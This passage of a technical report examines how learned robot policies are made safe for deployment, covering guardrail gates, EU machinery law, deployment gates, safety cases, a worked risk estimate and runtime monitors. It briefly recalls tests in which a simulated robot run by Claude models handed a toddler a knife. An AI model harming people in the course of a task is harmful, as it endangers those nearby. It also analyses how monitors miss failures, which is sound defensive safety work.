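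It is unclear how well FEARL would work for manipulation. The robots in these tests chose between three or four motions and had to avoid touching anything. An arm has to touch brackets but not people, so the safety rules would need sensors that can distinguish brackets from people. Corsi and colleagues also acknowledge that their rules can't express hazards that depend on what an object is, such as a glass placed too close to the edge of a table.

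### Harm without a collision

A household robot can hand a toddler a knife slowly and gently, as the simulated robot did in the tests of Claude models described earlier, without breaking any limit on speed, distance or force. A care robot can also stay within those limits while bringing a patient the wrong medicine. Stopping the robot may not help once the danger is apparent. A robot that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil can still scald someone who bumps into it, and a gripper that opens when it loses power can drop a knife on somebody's foot.

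Design can remove some of these hazards. A spring can keep the gripper closed without power, and a locked medicine drawer can open only when a barcode matches the patient's. The European Union's machinery law requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards through design where possible before they add protective devices or warnings. But a home has too many dangerous objects to fit each one with a lock.

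*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for several separate protections outside the policy. Monitors assess the robot's perception, plans and motions. A "decision gate" rejects inappropriate plans, such as putting a hot pan on a wooden table, and an "action gate" enforces physical limits just before the motors move. Neither gate can replace the other, because a collision filter has no information about what objects such as knives are used for, and a language model is too slow to prevent a collision.

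The gates can also share information. In the paper's main example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks toward its path. The monitor increases the distance that the action gate has to keep from the child, for instance from 0.3 to 1 meter. The robot then slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away, whereas a simple rule against hot objects near children would make it freeze while holding the pan. If the robot can't keep the larger distance, the decision gate rejects the plan or asks a person.

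An alternative is to train safe behavior into the policy itself. Kim and colleagues accept that this improves typical behavior, but object that nothing then stops an unusual mistake from reaching the motors. Their objection seems right, although their paper contains no experiments and its examples don't prove that their particular arrangement is necessary. A fenced-off arm that handles only brackets probably has little use for a decision gate. Their argument is stronger for homes, where nobody can list all the hazards beforehand.

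The decision gate is the weak point of the proposal. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may be slow, and that a gate built on a foundation model may share training data, and therefore mistakes, with the policy it checks. The visual judge Guardian missed 24 percent of failures. A gate that missed the same share of dangerous plans would reduce hazardous events from bad plans by about a factor of four. That reduction is useful, but far smaller than what a level d protective stop can achieve for collisions.

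### Robots that fall when the power is cut

Cutting the power makes most robot arms safer, because their brakes hold them in place. But a humanoid that balances on two legs may fall over without power. If a 1.7-meter robot toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 meters a second. Crouching or sitting down first would be safer, but the balance controller, its sensors and the battery would have to keep working during the emergency. They would become part of the safety function, making it much more complicated than a relay that cuts the power.

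ISO is developing a standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1. It applies to industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. ISO listed it as a committee draft in June 2026, an early stage at which national experts comment on the text. In September, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported that, according to one guide, none of five ISO texts for humanoid and legged robots had been published. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025, which would put publication around mid-2028.

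The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or limit public access, so it wouldn't apply to a humanoid that folds towels in a home. A planned Part 2 would cover how companies integrate these robots into particular applications.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and to design the machine so that faults and errors in its control system don't create hazards. A power failure must not create a hazard either, and the machine must not drop anything it is holding. It must also be stable enough not to fall over. These last requirements are difficult for a balancing humanoid. Where the state of the art doesn't allow manufacturers to meet an objective fully, they must come as close as possible.

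Additional rules apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must keep them within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. If software performs a safety function in such a machine, the manufacturer must make it possible to record data on the software's safety decisions, and that data must be kept for a year.

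The strictest procedure applies when machine learning with self-evolving behavior performs a safety function, and it requires the manufacturer to involve a notified body, an independent organization that assesses whether products comply. This covers safety components sold separately and systems built into a machine, but for a built-in system the procedure applies only to that system. Ordinary devices for detecting people are in a less strict category. According to the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), manufacturers can declare the compliance of products in that category themselves if they fully apply harmonized standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

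The invented arm's learned policy therefore doesn't by itself require a notified body, as long as the light curtain and safety controller protect people. If the manufacturer replaced the light curtain with a camera and a neural network that recognizes hands, the network would perform a safety function, and the stricter procedure could apply.

The EU Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is uncertain which neural networks qualify. A network that learns during operation presumably does, but most networks don't change once deployed. Intertek, which sells certification services, takes the broad view in *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* that even a pre-trained model may count if it adapts its behavior during operation. The European Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation that could clarify this, though it won't be legally binding. As of November 2026, its editors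 had not fully agreed on the text about AI-based safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

Separate safety functions also make it easier to update the policy. The law treats a change to a machine already in use as a "substantial modification" only if the change was not planned by the manufacturer, creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and requires certain additional protection. A planned policy update would not meet this definition if it made the invented arm drop more brackets but the light curtain and speed limits were still sufficient.

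The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, human oversight and accuracy requirements, but these will no longer apply directly to AI in machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, moved machinery to a different part of the Act and requires the Commission to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation instead. These requirements must apply by August 2, 2028. The regulation also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as certain biometric systems, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

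Those requirements will cover AI that is a safety component of a machine, and AI systems that are themselves machinery products. The amended definition of a safety component includes AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. According to the recitals, AI used only for automation or convenience doesn't perform a safety function, but the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people. A policy that could injure someone by moving the arm wrongly might therefore count as a safety component, unless separate protection keeps its mistakes from endangering anyone.

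## Combining the evidence into a decision to deploy

Safety functions can keep a bad policy from injuring people, but someone still has to decide whether the whole robot is good enough to deploy. By then a team may have a success rate from trials, a monitor's detection and false-alarm rates, simulator results and the calculated failure rate of a protective stop. These numbers have different units and depend on different assumptions.

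A weighted score is the simplest way to combine the evidence, but it lets success and speed make up for poor safety. Suppose a company gives the invented arm up to 50 points for success, 30 for speed and 20 for safety. An arm that completes every pick at full speed gets 80 points even if it hits someone every day and earns none for safety. A deployment gate prevents this by keeping any arm that misses the safety threshold out of use, whatever its other scores. A safety case goes further by linking each claim to its evidence and assumptions.

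*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, advises against merging different kinds of evidence into one number. It proposes six levels of trustworthiness, and a robot can't reach a higher level than its weakest safety-critical dimension allows. It also recommends reporting the safe-success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task without an unacceptable violation. If a robot arm succeeds on 960 of 1,000 picks but passes too close to a worker in 10 of those 960, its safe-success rate is 95 percent.

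### A score and five gates in ROBOGATE

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) uses both a weighted score and gates to judge simulated robots that pick up and place objects. It first searches for the conditions in which a robot starts to fail, varying up to eight properties, including the object's friction and mass, the number of obstacles and the error in the joint positions.

In the first stage, a Franka arm with a two-fingered gripper and a UR5e arm with a suction gripper each made 10,000 attempts, spread evenly over the possible values. A program then picked the ranges in which the Franka succeeded 30 to 70 percent of the time, and the Franka made another 10,000 attempts there. Ranges in which an arm almost always succeeds or almost always fails reveal little about where the boundary lies. The whole search took less than 14 hours on one graphics card.

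From the Franka's attempts, Kim fitted a formula for the friction coefficient at which half the attempts succeed, given a mass of $m$ kilograms:

$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419\,m}{3.691 - 1.400\,m}$$

This gives 0.43 for a 100-gram object and 0.82 for a one-kilogram object, so heavier objects need a better grip. (The paper's text gives 0.62 for one kilogram, which doesn't match the formula.) Testers could use such a map to choose which parts to try on a real robot. But the map shows where half the attempts fail, and a factory needs to know where one in 200 fails. The robots in the search also followed a script, and a learned policy may fail under quite different conditions.

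Kim tests a policy in 68 scenarios, some ordinary and some with difficulties such as clutter, dim light or transparent objects. The policy has to pass all five gates in the table. The score uses some of the same measures as the gates and some others.

| Measure | Gate | Points in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp success | At least 92 percent | 30 |
| Collisions | Zero | 25 |
| Average time per attempt | At most 1.1 times the baseline | 20 |
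| Dropped objects | At most 3 percent | Not scored |
| Missed grasps | At most 1.2 times the baseline rate | Not scored |
| Success in edge cases | No gate | 15 |
| Success compared with the baseline | No gate | 10 |

The results show how a score can hide a serious failure. A version of GR00T N1.6 missed the object in all 68 scenarios but never collided, and it scored 49 out of 100. The scripted controller succeeded in all 68 and scored 76. (Neither score fits the published formula, which gives at most 45 points to a policy that never succeeds and at least 80 to a flawless one.) A policy with one collision could score about 75, almost the same as the scripted controller. The gates reject both the policy that never succeeds and the one that collides.

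Passing a gate means little if the test had too few trials, though. By the rule of three, no collisions in 68 trials is still consistent with a collision rate as high as about 3/68, or 4.4 percent, which would be 44 collisions a shift for the invented arm. A policy that collides in 1 percent of attempts has about an even chance of passing. Without a minimum number of trials, a "zero collisions" gate is easier to pass with a shorter test, since a policy is less likely to collide in 20 trials than in 2,000.

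The success gate has a similar weakness. A policy with 63 successes in 68 trials passes, but the 95 percent interval for its success rate runs from 84 to 97 percent. Comparing the lower end of the interval with the gate would be safer. The threshold also has to suit the job. At 92 percent success, the hypothetical arm would fail 80 times a shift, which is 16 times the limit in its claim.

All seven VLAs that Kim tested had a success rate of zero, including the GR00T version above, which had succeeded 97.65 percent of the time on a set of LIBERO tasks in another simulator. Kim concludes that benchmark results don't predict readiness for industry, and attributes the gap to differences in images, physics and objects. That seems right, but the zeros may partly reflect how the policies were connected to the simulator. The scripted controller's success shows that the tasks were possible, but not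 that the camera images and motion scaling suited the VLAs. All the tests so far were in simulation, and Kim plans 500 trials on a real Franka to check the failure boundary.

### Ando's gated score and evidence card

Ando, in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* (2026), applies gates to the whole installation, including the robot, the site, the people who look after it and the safety equipment. Each dimension $j$ gets an evidence score $s_j$. In its simplest form, the readiness score is

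$$\Psi = \prod_{g\,\in\,\text{critical}} \mathbb{1}[\,s_g \ge \theta_g\,]\;\sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{critical}} w_j\, s_j$$

where $\theta_g$ is the threshold for gate $g$ and $w_j$ is a weight. If any critical dimension falls below its threshold, the whole score is zero. The critical dimensions are safety, security, governance, readiness for updates, and the ability to detect when the robot has left its operating domain. Weaknesses such as high maintenance costs lower the score without blocking deployment.

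The formula comes without thresholds, so one company could set the safety threshold at 0.5 and another at 0.9, and they would reach opposite decisions about a robot that scores 0.7. It also doesn't specify how to turn, for example, 68 trials without a collision into a safety score. Ando accepts that the scheme has no universal thresholds and that nobody has shown on a large scale that it predicts later problems. The weights are mostly guesses until someone runs the test the paper proposes, which is to score robots at the start of a pilot and see whether those with better scores later need fewer interventions.

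Ando's deployment-evidence card is more useful right away. On this short form, developers report, among other things, the success rate without human help, setup time, the slowest response times, the intervention rate and whether they tested reverting to an earlier version. They write "not measured" where they have no number. On this card, Figure's published results from BMW would show 1,250 hours and 90,000 parts but no figure for interventions. The card can't make a company measure anything, but it would make gaps in the evidence much harder to overlook.

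### Safety cases

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Engineers often draw the safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, which has standard symbols for claims, evidence, context and assumptions.

For the hypothetical arm, the top claim is that it causes at most one hazardous event per 10,000 hours in its operating domain. One supporting claim might be that the arm stops before a hand that crosses the light curtain can reach it, with measured stopping times as evidence. Another might be that nobody can reach the arm without crossing the curtain, which an inspector can check.

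*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) has an example diagram that records the assumption that the engineers have identified all hazards, which a score cannot record. If the hypothetical arm can throw a bracket over the light curtain and nobody thought of this, the top claim may be false even though the stopping times are correct.

A team that wants to deploy a robot can easily end up collecting only favorable evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore lists defeaters, which are reasons an argument might be wrong. For example, a monitor may become outdated as sensors degrade or the surroundings change, and overcautious safeguards may lead to unsafe behavior elsewhere. In a factory, workers might learn to bypass a light curtain that keeps stopping the arm for no reason.

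#### AMLAS

AMLAS is a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains its six stages using the example of a network that detects stop signs for a self-driving car. The right-hand column of the table applies the stages to the invented arm.

| Stage | Stop-sign detector | Invented arm |
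|---|---|---|
| Scope | Must detect signs within 80 meters in 95 percent of video frames | Must not drop brackets where people stand |
| Requirements | A detection score of at least 0.90, also in rain, fog and glare | At most one such drop per 10,000 picks, also with a full bin |
| Data | Images that represent the roads | Demonstrations with all twelve brackets |
| Training | A record of why the developers chose this network | The same, including how they chose the checkpoint |
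| Verification | Separate images, many of them difficult | New robot trials, many with hooked brackets |
| Deployment | Tests on the car's own computer and a log of assumptions | Tests on the arm's own computer and a log of camera position and lighting |

The requirements stage is harder for a robot policy than for a detector. Engineers can check a detector one image at a time, but whether a motion leads to a drop depends on the motions that follow, so they can verify a requirement about drops only by letting the robot act. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that AMLAS mainly covers networks for perception and prediction and has to be combined with a safety case for the whole system.

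The method also takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a complete safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking component, reports that AMLAS produces 34 separate pieces of evidence. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to networks that learn by trial and error, using a delivery vehicle as its example, but leaves a demonstration on a physical robot to future work.

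#### The nearest model for an action model

The closest published template for a VLA's safety case comes from driving. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers cars that accept spoken or written instructions. Such a car can cause an accident by obeying an instruction, for instance if a passenger tells it to reverse while someone is standing behind it.

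Yu and colleagues start with a standard hazard analysis, which pairs each possible malfunction with nine situations, such as changing lanes or stopping, and rates how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. They add a list of safe instructions and their expected outcomes. They use these to build two reusable argument patterns, one to show that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one to show that it carries out safe ones. Both are necessary, because a car could be safe by refusing every instruction, but nobody could use it.

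They then used the patterns to build a partial safety case for SimLingo, a driving VLA that runs in a simulator. In it, they claim that SimLingo "is able to reject dangerous instructions" without saying how often it has to do so, which means a single rejected instruction would be enough to support the claim. Anyone adapting the patterns should specify a required rate. For the invented arm, a better claim would be that it leaves a forbidden bracket in the bin in at least 999 of 1,000 cases.

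Nobody seems to have published a complete safety case for a learned manipulation policy. *AI-Enabled Monitoring of Space Robotics Telemetry* (Casey, Naik and colleagues, 2025) comes close in one respect, because it presents a structured safety argument, but for an AI system that monitors data from a robotic arm used in human spaceflight rather than one that moves the arm. The argument includes the risk that operators come to trust the monitor too much and stop paying attention, which also applies to factory monitors.

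### A worked decision for the invented arm

Every number in this example is invented. The team tests version 3 of the arm's policy on 5,000 picks drawn at random from its operating domain, and 15 of them fail. The 95 percent interval runs from 1.8 to 4.9 failures per 1,000 picks, so its upper end is just below the limit of 5.

That interval assumes that failures are independent. If the bin is refilled every 50 picks and failures within the same filling have a correlation of only 0.01, the upper end rises to 5.5 and the arm does not pass its gate.

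For hazardous events, the team can't run the 30,000 hours that a direct test would take. It multiplies several inputs instead.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Picks per hour | 125 | Known |
| Failure rate | 4.9 per 1,000 picks | Upper end of the measured interval |
| Failures the monitor misses | 20 percent | Measured on 40 failures |
| Missed failures that could injure someone within reach | 10 percent | Engineers' judgment |
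| Chance that someone is within reach | 1 percent | Observed in the hall |
| Dangerous cases the safety functions don't prevent | 5 percent | Engineers' judgment |

The expected number of hazardous events per hour is

$$125 \times 0.0049 \times 0.20 \times 0.10 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 \approx 6.1 \times 10^{-6}$$

or one in about 163,000 hours, 16 times better than the limit. A number like that from only 40 hours of trials should make anyone suspicious. Two of the inputs are judgments, and the multiplication assumes that each percentage still holds in the cases left over from the step before.

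#### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Average hours between hazardous events |
|---|---|
| None | 163,000 |
| Failure rate is the observed 3.0 per 1,000 | 267,000 |
| Monitor misses 35 percent of failures | 93,000 |
| 18 percent of missed failures could injure someone | 91,000 |
| Someone is within reach in 10 percent of these cases | 16,000 |
| Safety functions fail to prevent half of the dangerous cases | 16,000 |

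More trials of the same kind would help little, because the ends of the failure-rate interval differ only by a factor of 2.7. The trials alone can support the 18 percent in the fourth row, since none of the 15 failures was dangerous.

The presence of people and the coverage of the safety functions matter much more. The 1 percent is the average chance over the whole shift that someone is near the arm, but the chance may be higher after a bracket falls, because a worker may come to pick it up. Nearly all of the 5 percent consists of hazards that the light curtain doesn't cover, such as a heavy part falling on a foot outside it. Broken components contribute little. If the protective stop fails dangerously once in 2 million hours and someone tests it every 2,000 hours, it is out of action only 0.05 percent of the time on average. If the 1 percent and the 5 percent are both ten times higher than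 assumed, the arm causes one hazardous event every 1,600 hours and clearly misses its limit.

The calculation also assumes that only failed picks can hurt someone. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for "unsafe success", gives a counterexample. A robot has to move a coffee can onto a plate, but a bottle is resting on the can. The robot completes the task by getting the can to the plate, even though the bottle falls.

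If one in 10,000 of the arm's successful picks included a motion that could injure someone, the expected number of hazardous events would double, to one in about 81,000 hours, because successes are so much more common than failures. The 5,000 trials can't rule this out. Even if someone reviewed every recording and found no such motion, the rate could be as high as 6 in 10,000.

#### If the monitor and the policy fail together

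The monitor misses 20 percent of all failures on average, but it may miss a much larger share of the dangerous ones, for example if glare hides a worker's sleeve from the policy and also makes the scene look normal to the monitor. If it misses all the dangerous ones, the arm causes one hazardous event in about 33,000 hours. That is still within the limit, because the light curtain doesn't depend on the camera.

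Now suppose the company has replaced the light curtain with a neural network that detects hands in the same camera's images. If the glare also makes this network miss half of the dangerous cases, a hazardous event occurs about once every 3,300 hours. This happens because the components fail at the same moments, not because any of them has become worse on average.

*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) describes a special case in which multiplying probabilities is still justified. One of the two protections must be so simple and so thoroughly analyzed that it may plausibly have no design faults at all, which would be hard to claim for a neural network. The chance that both fail is then at most the complex protection's failure probability times the probability that the simple one has any fault. *Modeling the probability of failure on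 demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) restates this bound. If the arm's policy moves dangerously in 1 of 1,000 encounters with a hand, and engineers are 99 percent sure that the stop's logic is faultless, the chance that both fail in a given encounter is at most 1 in 100,000, not counting hardware failures.

#### Whether the monitor is worth its false alarms

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring how much a monitor improves safety, how much hazard remains despite it, and how much useful work is lost because of it (its availability cost). *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to a vision system for landing aircraft. Two monitors together reduced the remaining hazard from 0.202 to 0.127, but their availability cost was 0.275.

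The trade-off is even worse for the invented arm. At two minutes each, the monitor's roughly 100 false alarms a shift would stop the arm for more than three hours. The monitor reduces hazardous events from one in 33,000 hours to one in 163,000, but the arm already meets the limit of one in 10,000 without it. The team would probably do better to use the monitor's scores to choose which recordings people review, rather than to halt the arm. In a home without a light curtain, the same monitor might well be worth the interruptions.

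On these numbers, the arm is ready for a supervised pilot but not for unattended work. The pilot should measure how often people come near the arm and identify which hazards the light curtain doesn't cover, since the decision depends mostly on those.

### What the other evidence can contribute

The failure rate above excludes the policy's internal metrics because nobody knows how to convert a held-out action error of 2 degrees, or a given amount of disagreement between two networks, into failures per 1,000 picks. A good internal metric therefore can't make up for a missed gate or trials that nobody ran.

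Indirect evidence can still influence the decision to deploy. An unusually high action error is enough reason to block a release before any robot trial. If two networks disagree mainly about hooked brackets, testers can spend more trials on those. A simulator can narrow the interval around the estimated success rate when paired trials show that it predicts the robot's failures. A visual judge can help count outcomes once people have measured its errors.

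The best argument against relying so heavily on robot trials is that they are too few and too narrow to justify deployment on their own. Twelve types of bracket, three lighting settings and four fill levels of the bin make 144 combinations, so 5,000 picks give about 35 for each. If none of the 35 fails, the failure rate for that combination could still be almost 9 percent. The trials also took place in one week, with one batch of parts and one camera that nobody had bumped yet. A simulator can run thousands of attempts at each combination overnight, and internal metrics are available for every pick the arm makes.

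This is a good argument against using trials alone, but the other evidence can't replace them. GR00T's results in two simulators differed by almost 98 percentage points, so a large number of simulated attempts can give a precise estimate that is completely wrong for the real robot. It is sensible to use simulators and internal metrics to search widely for weak spots, and robot trials to measure how often the arm fails there and across its normal work.

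### Staged release and retesting

A staged release exposes people to the robot gradually, so that mistaken assumptions show up while they can do little harm. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes a sequence from simulation through controlled physical tests to a limited pilot, in which the team can return to an earlier stage based on the results of each one.

The invented arm could first work behind a closed fence while the team measures its failure rate. In the pilot, it would work behind the light curtain while a supervisor watches. The team would log every time a hand breaks a beam while the arm is moving toward it. These near misses happen far more often than injuries, so they would give the team evidence of how often people reach into the arm's path within weeks instead of years. Only then would the arm work unattended, with people checking a random sample of its picks.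 The team should write down beforehand which results allow the next stage and which end the current one, because it may otherwise be tempted to explain away a bad week.

After release, the team has to notice if the failure rate rises. Kim suggests tracking success over the last 100 attempts and warning when it drops by 5 percent, but this is too insensitive for a policy that rarely fails. If the invented arm's failures rise from 3 to 30 a shift, a given block of 100 picks has only an 8 percent chance of triggering the warning. Counting failures over a whole shift works better. A warning at nine or more failures would almost certainly catch such a rise, and if the rate stayed at 3, it would go off by chance in only about one shift in 260.

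Some changes should trigger new tests even if nothing has gone wrong. The table lists the main ones for the invented arm.

| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the policy | Failure rate, the monitor's thresholds and detection rate | Robot trials, with the monitor running |
| Camera moved or replaced | The same, and the visual judge's error rates | Robot trials, with people checking the judge |
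| New site | Failure rate, presence of people, coverage of the safety functions | Hazard analysis and the supervised pilot |
| New gripper or faster arm | Failure rate, stopping distance, contact force | Safety measurements first, then robot trials |
| New computer or software library | Response time, possibly the motions themselves | A smaller set of trials on the new computer |

The last row is easy to forget. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, developers compress a network to fit the vehicle's computer. This reduces the precision of the network's weights, so engineers have to rerun the verification tests on that computer.

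A better policy can also make the whole system less safe. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022) simulated a self-driving car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor. Further training sometimes made the controller safer but the car more dangerous, because the monitor became less effective. Suppose an update to the invented arm cuts its dangerous motions from 40 to 20 a year, but the monitor catches only 10 of the 20, when it used to catch 36 of the 40. The number it misses rises from 4 to 10 a year. Testing the new policy without its monitor would show the drop in dangerous motions but not the rise in missed ones.

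Repeating the 5,000 picks takes five shifts, about a quarter of a working month. The arm can do useful work in the meantime if someone checks each tray and the previous version stays installed so the team can switch back the same day. Moving to a new site takes longer because nobody there knows yet how often people will reach into the bin.
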